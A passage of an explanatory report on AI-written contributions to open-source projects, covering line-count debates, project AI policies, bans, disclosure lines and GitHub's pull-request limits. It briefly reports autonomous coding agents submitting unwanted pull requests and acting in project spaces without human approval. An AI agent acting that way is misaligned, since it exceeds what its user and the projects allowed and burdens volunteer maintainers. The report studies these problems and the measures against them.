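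He found similar problems elsewhere. An agent proposed a cache (a store of saved results) that the program didn't need, and wrote complicated logic for a situation that can't arise on GitLab. It also wrote code in several places to build web addresses by hand, although CCMenu already had functions for this, and that code often left out an option that developers use for testing. Gregorein's method would not have revealed these faults, because they have almost no effect on what a user sees.

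Doernenburg calls this an anecdote, and it covers one feature in one program. He tried two sets of tools from 2025. He felt he gained little from Windsurf with Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 needed less guidance and wrote better code, though "by no means high quality code", and he now uses it regularly. Newer models may avoid the token mistake, but the example still shows how an experienced developer can spot damage that a compiler and a user would both miss.

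### The argument over counting lines

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in 1988 that people should regard lines of code as spent, not produced, because somebody has to understand and maintain each one. On this view, Tan's 37,000 lines a day create a lot of work for whoever maintains them.

Willison (2026) partly disagrees in *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*. He says that before agents, 200 lines of working, debugged code was an incredibly good day for an engineer, and 50 or 60 was more usual. He considers an increase to 1,000 lines a day with an agent very meaningful "as long as the code is the same quality", which for him includes tests and maintainability.

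These figures also make Tan's comparison look odd. TBPN Digest puts his output at 36,000 lines a day. If "90 times" refers to lines, he would have written 400 a day in 2013, twice Willison's figure for an incredibly good day. Compared with Willison's usual 50 or 60, 36,000 is at least 600 times as many. Either Tan was exceptionally fast in 2013 or "90 times" refers to something other than raw lines.

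Willison and the critics disagree less than it seems, because they tend to imagine different uses of the extra lines. Suppose the web shop wants shipping prices for 30 countries:

| | What the developer delivers | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Without an agent | Shipping prices, kept in a table | 35 |
| With an agent, same quality | Shipping prices, returns and parcel tracking, each as concise as before | 105 |
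| With an agent, lower quality | Shipping prices, with four nearly identical lines per country | 120 |

The developer with 105 lines tripled the useful work, which is the gain Willison has in mind. The developer with 120 lines delivered nothing extra and left more code to maintain, which is what the critics fear, yet ranks slightly higher by line count. If quality is equal and the shop needs the new features, a critic has little reason to object to the 105 lines.

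Agents don't reliably meet that condition on their own. Doernenburg's agents duplicated code that CCMenu already had, and the agents that Orlanski and colleagues tested tended to do something similar. Willison accepts this, saying equal quality is possible but takes a huge amount of skill and experience.

Line counts are even less useful for judging a translation. Bun went from about 535,000 lines of Zig to about 780,000 of Rust, though the second figure may include comments that the first leaves out. The increase doesn't show productivity, since Bun does essentially the same job as before, and treating it only as a drawback would ignore the memory bugs that the port removed.

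Willison also sees two problems that remain even when every line of code is good. Developers used to drop their stranger ideas because features took so long to write. When a feature takes five minutes, they add it, and the program "grows little weird bumps in funny different directions". Eventually its parts no longer fit together, and decisions about it become harder.

A developer who can produce code a hundred times faster still can't keep a hundred times as much of it in mind. Willison suggests employing several engineers and dividing the code among them. A company can do that more easily than a volunteer project with one or two maintainers.

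## Rules and filters for incoming contributions

Volunteer projects can rarely hire more reviewers, so some now restrict what outsiders may send them. About one in eight popular GitHub projects has written rules on AI, and most of these rules allow AI-written code under certain conditions. GitHub has also given maintainers new ways to limit pull requests. There is hardly any evidence yet on whether these measures improve contributions or only reduce their number.

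### What the written policies require

Hora and Robbes searched the contribution guidelines of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories for rules on AI (*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, 2026). Hora and colleagues later searched 2,000 repositories, this time including the files that instruct coding agents, and added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organizations.

| | Hora and Robbes | Hora and colleagues |
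|---|---|---|
| Repositories with an AI policy | 118 of 1,000 | 245 of 2,000 |
| Policies classified | 118 | 281 |
| Allow AI-written code | 78% | 83% |
| Actively welcome or encourage it | 51% | 7% |
| Discourage or forbid it | 22% | 15% |
| Require disclosure | 51% | 49% |
| Require close human involvement | 74% | 67% |

Both searches found a policy in about 12% of repositories. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since some projects keep their rules on a separate website.

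The two studies agree that most policies allow AI, but they don't reveal a trend because they sorted policies differently. Hora and colleagues see no move towards restriction, because the permissive share rose from 78% to 83%. But between the same two studies, the share of projects that welcome AI fell from 51% to 7%, which can't really have happened within months. The earlier study's non-permissive 22% includes Mastodon, whose maintainers write only that they generally don't encourage AI-assisted contributions, while the later study's 15% covers outright bans.

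Maintainers are stricter about AI use in conversation than in code. In the larger study, 28% of policies forbid AI-written comments and discussion, and 14% permit them. This fits complaints from Lamb and de Icaza about contributors who answer a reviewer's questions with chatbot output.

The most common measure against slop is to close the pull request, but 39 policies include the threat of a ban for the sender and 26 prohibit contributions from autonomous agents. The guidelines of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, contain an instruction for such agents to remove the project from their list of targets, which helps only if the agent reads the file and follows it.

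### Bans

The Zig programming language project accepts no AI-generated content, "whether it be code or prose". Supporters of such bans often have reasons beyond reducing the number of contributions to review. According to RedMonk, the Linux distribution Gentoo banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 over copyright, quality and the environmental cost of training models. Michał Górny, who proposed the ban, also called it a good PR move, because many Gentoo users value an old-school approach to engineering.

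A ban on AI-generated code is hard to enforce. In the forum thread *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies*, one user asked how anybody could tell whether AI had written a piece of code, and pointed out that automated detectors are very inaccurate. A ban therefore works best against people who are honest about their tools. Godot refused a fix from de Icaza that it might have accepted if he hadn't disclosed that he used AI.

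Members of Codeberg, a nonprofit alternative to GitHub, voted 358 to 144 in July 2026 to exclude "vibe-coded" projects. Linuxiac's *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI* reports that the new terms cover repositories consisting mainly of AI-generated code. The rule governs what Codeberg hosts, not what maintainers may merge. Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* says the change is unlikely to affect maintainers who have accepted some AI-written contributions.

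Codeberg's complaint is partly about money. Some projects with one developer and almost no users consume as much storage and testing time as its largest community projects, while the price of one type of drive has risen from €700 to €3,700. The programmer Armin Ronacher objects that the rule is vague, since he couldn't say what percentage of his own recent projects AI wrote. He suggests that if the problem is spam and heavy resource use, Codeberg should write rules against those. That would solve the cost problem more directly, but a storage limit wouldn't achieve Codeberg's other aim of hosting software that people maintain together. SourceHut (2026), another code host, decided in August to change its terms too.

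### Disclosure

Under the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, contributors who use AI are supposed to add the line "Assisted-by: LLM" to their patches. Until July 2026 the line had to name the agent and the model version. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed dropping the names, arguing that they gave AI companies free advertising and maintainers little information. Jonathan Corbet replied that at least one maintainer was deleting the "Assisted-by" lines before applying patches, which seemed to undermine the whole policy.

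Kernel developers also disagreed about the purpose of the attribution line. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wrote in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* that he wanted to know when a patch involved AI because he would review it differently, and that he didn't care about statistics.

The label works only if people use it, and few senders of slop disclose anything. Projects also make conflicting demands. The maintainers of requests, a popular Python library, tell contributors to remove any line that names an AI as co-author, while those of RustPython require an "Assisted-by" line and forbid the "Co-authored-by" line that many agents add by default. These rules affect research, because studies of agent code rely heavily on such lines.

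Under the kernel's guidance on bug reports, an AI assistant that finds a significant bug must try to reproduce it, write and test a fix, and state plainly what it couldn't test. A person must send the report. These requirements look more useful than disclosing AI use alone, because a reviewer can check a reproduction and a tested fix without trusting the sender or knowing who wrote the code.

### Human responsibility

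LLVM adopted its policy after a rise in AI-assisted "nuisance contributions" during 2025, according to *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. The policy requires people to understand what they submit, bans agents that act in LLVM's spaces without human approval, and forbids using AI to fix "good first issues", the easy tasks that maintainers set aside for beginners. These issues are rarely urgent, and an agent that fixes one deprives a beginner of the chance to learn from it. RedMonk quotes Craig McLuckie of the software company Stacklok, who says such issues now attract a flood of low-quality AI code in less than 24 hours.

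When a pull request seems to break the rules, an LLVM maintainer pastes a standard reply asking the sender to justify it. The sender can then make the change smaller or more useful. If that fails, moderators can lock the conversation. Pasting the reply takes seconds and gives an honest newcomer a second chance. The project behind the build tool webpack has adopted much of the same text.

Ghostty's rules are harsher. In August 2025, the project began requiring contributors to disclose AI use. It later restricted AI-written contributions from outsiders to issues its maintainers had already accepted. People who send obvious slop now go on a public denouncement list, which blocks them from Ghostty. Other projects may use the list too.

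Blocking accounts through such a list could have prevented at most 40% of the roughly 1,780 slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected. The pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, and even if every project had shared one list and blocked each account after its first offence, those first offences would still have arrived. The threat of public shaming might also have deterred some people.

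### Closing the door to outsiders

In January 2026, tldraw announced that it would automatically close every pull request from outside contributors. Ruiz, its founder, had added to the problem by using AI scripts to turn hasty notes into issues, some of which were nonsense. Contributors gave these issues to their own AI agents, which wrote code for them. "My low-effort issues were becoming low-effort pull requests", Ruiz wrote. Refusing outside code stops the pull requests but leaves the bad issues open.

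Under Hashimoto's Vouch system, newcomers can take part only after a trusted maintainer vouches for them. GitHub calls the system experimental and compares it to older ways of recording trust, such as the sign-off lines on Linux patches. Vouching saves reviewers from reading strangers' code, but someone still has to decide whom to trust. Newcomers who know nobody in the project may have no way to show what they can do.

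### GitHub's controls

Ruiz called tldraw's policy temporary, to last until GitHub offered better tools. GitHub introduced several over the following months.

| Date in 2026 | What maintainers can do |
|---|---|
| 13 February | Turn off pull requests, or accept them only from people with write access |
| 17 June | Limit how many pull requests each outsider can have open at once |
| Late June | Accept issues only from people with write access |
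| 6 August | Set the pull request limit for all of an organization's repositories together |

According to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026), turning pull requests off also hides existing ones, while restricting them keeps existing ones visible and open to comments. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026) describes the issue setting as a further step in controlling contributions. GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) presents the August change as saving maintainers of many repositories some administrative work.

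The limit introduced in June is the mildest of these controls. According to GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026), a contributor who reaches the limit must close a pull request or get one merged before opening another. Maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them write access. An agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit, but drafts don't.

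Limiting how many pull requests each person can have open should help against someone who opens ten in a day, as some people did at DataFusion. It does little against hundreds of people who each send one. At click, even a limit of one per person could have held back at most 35 of the 291 pull requests labelled as slop. The real number would be lower because the limit counts only open pull requests, so a maintainer who closes slop quickly frees the sender to submit more.

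GitHub acknowledges that the limit doesn't stop people who spread pull requests across hundreds of projects, and is looking for ways to catch them. It also plans to lift the limit automatically for contributors who have an older account, belong to the organization or have had a pull request merged before. Account age is the weakest of these signals. For example, the person who sent Neil three pointless typo fixes had been on GitHub since at least 2018. An earlier merge in the same project is at least evidence that its maintainers once found the person's work acceptable.

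Maintainers can now also archive pull requests. The newsletter Main Branch reports that archiving closes and locks a pull request and hides it from everyone except the repository's administrators. Maintainers therefore don't have to delete the record, but researchers who count slop from public data will miss archived pull requests.

### What GitHub measured

According to GitHub's post about the limits, developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026. These figures, the only ones in the post, help explain why maintainers want limits, but they cover the whole platform and don't show what happened in projects that turned the limits on.

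The other evidence is praise from three maintainers. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a tool for building AI agents, says the limit has "helped us want to review pull requests again". That is a benefit for a tired team, but GitHub chose the quotations, and none includes figures from before and after the limit.

GitHub also sells a coding agent, so it profits from a tool that produces some of the pull requests it is helping maintainers restrict. heise online's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop* criticizes GitHub's February announcement for playing down AI's role and notes that Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, is one of AI's biggest promoters. Also in February, RedMonk reported that maintainers couldn't block issues written with Copilot, which appear under the user's name with no sign of AI involvement. The new controls may still be useful, but GitHub's conflict of interest is a good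 reason to want outside measurements of them.

### Judging the sender or the code

Maintainers can decide which contributions to review by looking at who sent them or at the code itself. Checking a name takes seconds and leaves more time for people who have already proved reliable, but it can shut out a newcomer with a good fix. Reading the code is fairer but takes up reviewers' time, which the project lacks.

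Suppose the web shop receives 100 outside pull requests a month. Earlier contributors send 40, of which 30 are good, and newcomers send 60, of which 12 are good. A full review takes an hour and a quick look takes ten minutes.

| What the maintainers review | Hours | Good changes found | Good changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 42 | 0 |
| Earlier contributors' work only | 40 | 30 | 12 |
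| The same, plus a quick look at newcomers' work and a full review of the best 15 | 65 | 40 | 2 |

The last row assumes that the quick look picks out ten of the newcomers' 12 good changes. The maintainers then spend 25 extra hours finding them, or two and a half hours per good change. Reviewing everything would take another 35 hours and find only two more.

The argument for judging the code therefore depends on how much maintainers can tell from a quick look. AI has made bad pull requests harder to spot, because they can now come with tidy code, tests and a long description. If a quick look were no better than chance, the maintainers would find only three of the 12 good changes in the same 25 hours.

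Turning newcomers away may also save less time than it seems. One-time contributors sent few of the pull requests that Afroz and colleagues counted, and projects still merged around 40% of them. A rule against newcomers would also block the first attempts of future regular contributors. But the figures from Afroz and colleagues are from 2025, and a project like click receives far more slop from strangers than most projects do.

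Some maintainers judge a contribution by the effort behind it. In the discussion *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI*, about whether to bar first-time contributors from using AI, one participant said the question should be "did you put some effort into this?" Two or three corrected typos suggest a person learning how to contribute, while 57 across 32 documents suggest an automatic tool. This test treats experienced contributors and newcomers alike, but it can mislead because an experienced developer may write a useful fix in four minutes and a beginner may work all weekend on a bad one.

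### Edward Yang's proposal

Edward Yang, who has spent years helping to get outside contributions into the machine-learning library PyTorch, combines the two approaches in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*. Yang would give each contributor one chance. After a bad first attempt, they would have to show, in some way that takes more effort, that they deserve attention. Reviewers would close changes they don't want with a short explanation, and send unclear ones back without trying to work out what the author meant.

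If the idea behind a change is good and the change needs only routine corrections, Yang would have the maintainer take it over, let an agent finish it and merge it with credit to the original author. The maintainer then doesn't have to wait weeks for a reply and then read everything again. For the shipping function, the maintainer could accept the corrected price for heavy parcels and have an agent move it into the existing price table.

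The plan requires spending money on AI tools, and Yang suggests setting a budget for this. It also reduces checking, since Yang wouldn't require a second maintainer's approval for these changes when one approval is normally enough. The person who directs the agent would then be the only one to approve its work. Contributors would also learn less, and teaching them is a large part of why Godot and LLVM review beginners' code.

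Yang concedes that this is hard on beginners: "I'm pulling up the ladder… but you also have stilts now." The stilts are AI agents, which can answer a newcomer's questions about an unfamiliar project but can't supply the track record that maintainers increasingly ask for. Yang offers the plan as advice from experience and reports no results from it.

### Programs as first readers

Programs could do some of the initial review of contributions. In the sample Raskin and colleagues studied, about a fifth of the reasons maintainers gave for refusing slop were faults such as failed builds or duplicated work. A program could check for much of this without using a language model or guessing who wrote the code.

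Judging whether a change makes sense or whether anybody needs it is harder to automate. GitHub said in February that it was exploring automated triage, which would compare submissions with a project's guidelines and show maintainers the most promising first. LLVM allows AI review tools if a person chooses to use them and checks the result, but not tools that post comments nobody has read. Otherwise, contributors would spend time responding to the tools' mistakes.

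The evidence that AI review helps is encouraging but limited. It consists mainly of de Icaza's good experience with SwiftTerm and the time savings that AI users estimated in the Linux Foundation's survey. Neither source measured how many faults the tools missed or how many false alarms they raised. A good test would compare the time reviewers take and the faults they find in the same pull requests, with and without AI help.

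### Fewer submissions or better ones

A limit can shorten the queue without raising the share of good pull requests in it. Suppose the web shop receives 100 pull requests a month, 30 of them good, and a new limit cuts the total to 50. If 15 of those are good, the limit has removed good and bad work in equal proportion, and the project has lost 15 good changes. If 28 are good, the limit has removed mostly bad work, and the project has lost only two good changes. The maintainers save the same amount of reading either way, and an exhausted team may welcome even the first result.

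GitHub expects people who can have only a few pull requests open to choose their best work. If so, projects should merge a larger share of their pull requests after the limit takes effect. The number of good changes shouldn't fall much, and newcomers should keep coming back.

Hora and colleagues leave to future research whether such measures reduce slop without discouraging honest contributors. A simple before-and-after count would overstate the limit's effect because of regression to the mean, since maintainers are most likely to turn the limit on in an unusually bad month. An organization with many repositories could run a fairer test by turning the limit on in a randomly chosen half of them. It would also have to check whether contributors who reached the limit sent their pull requests to the other half instead.
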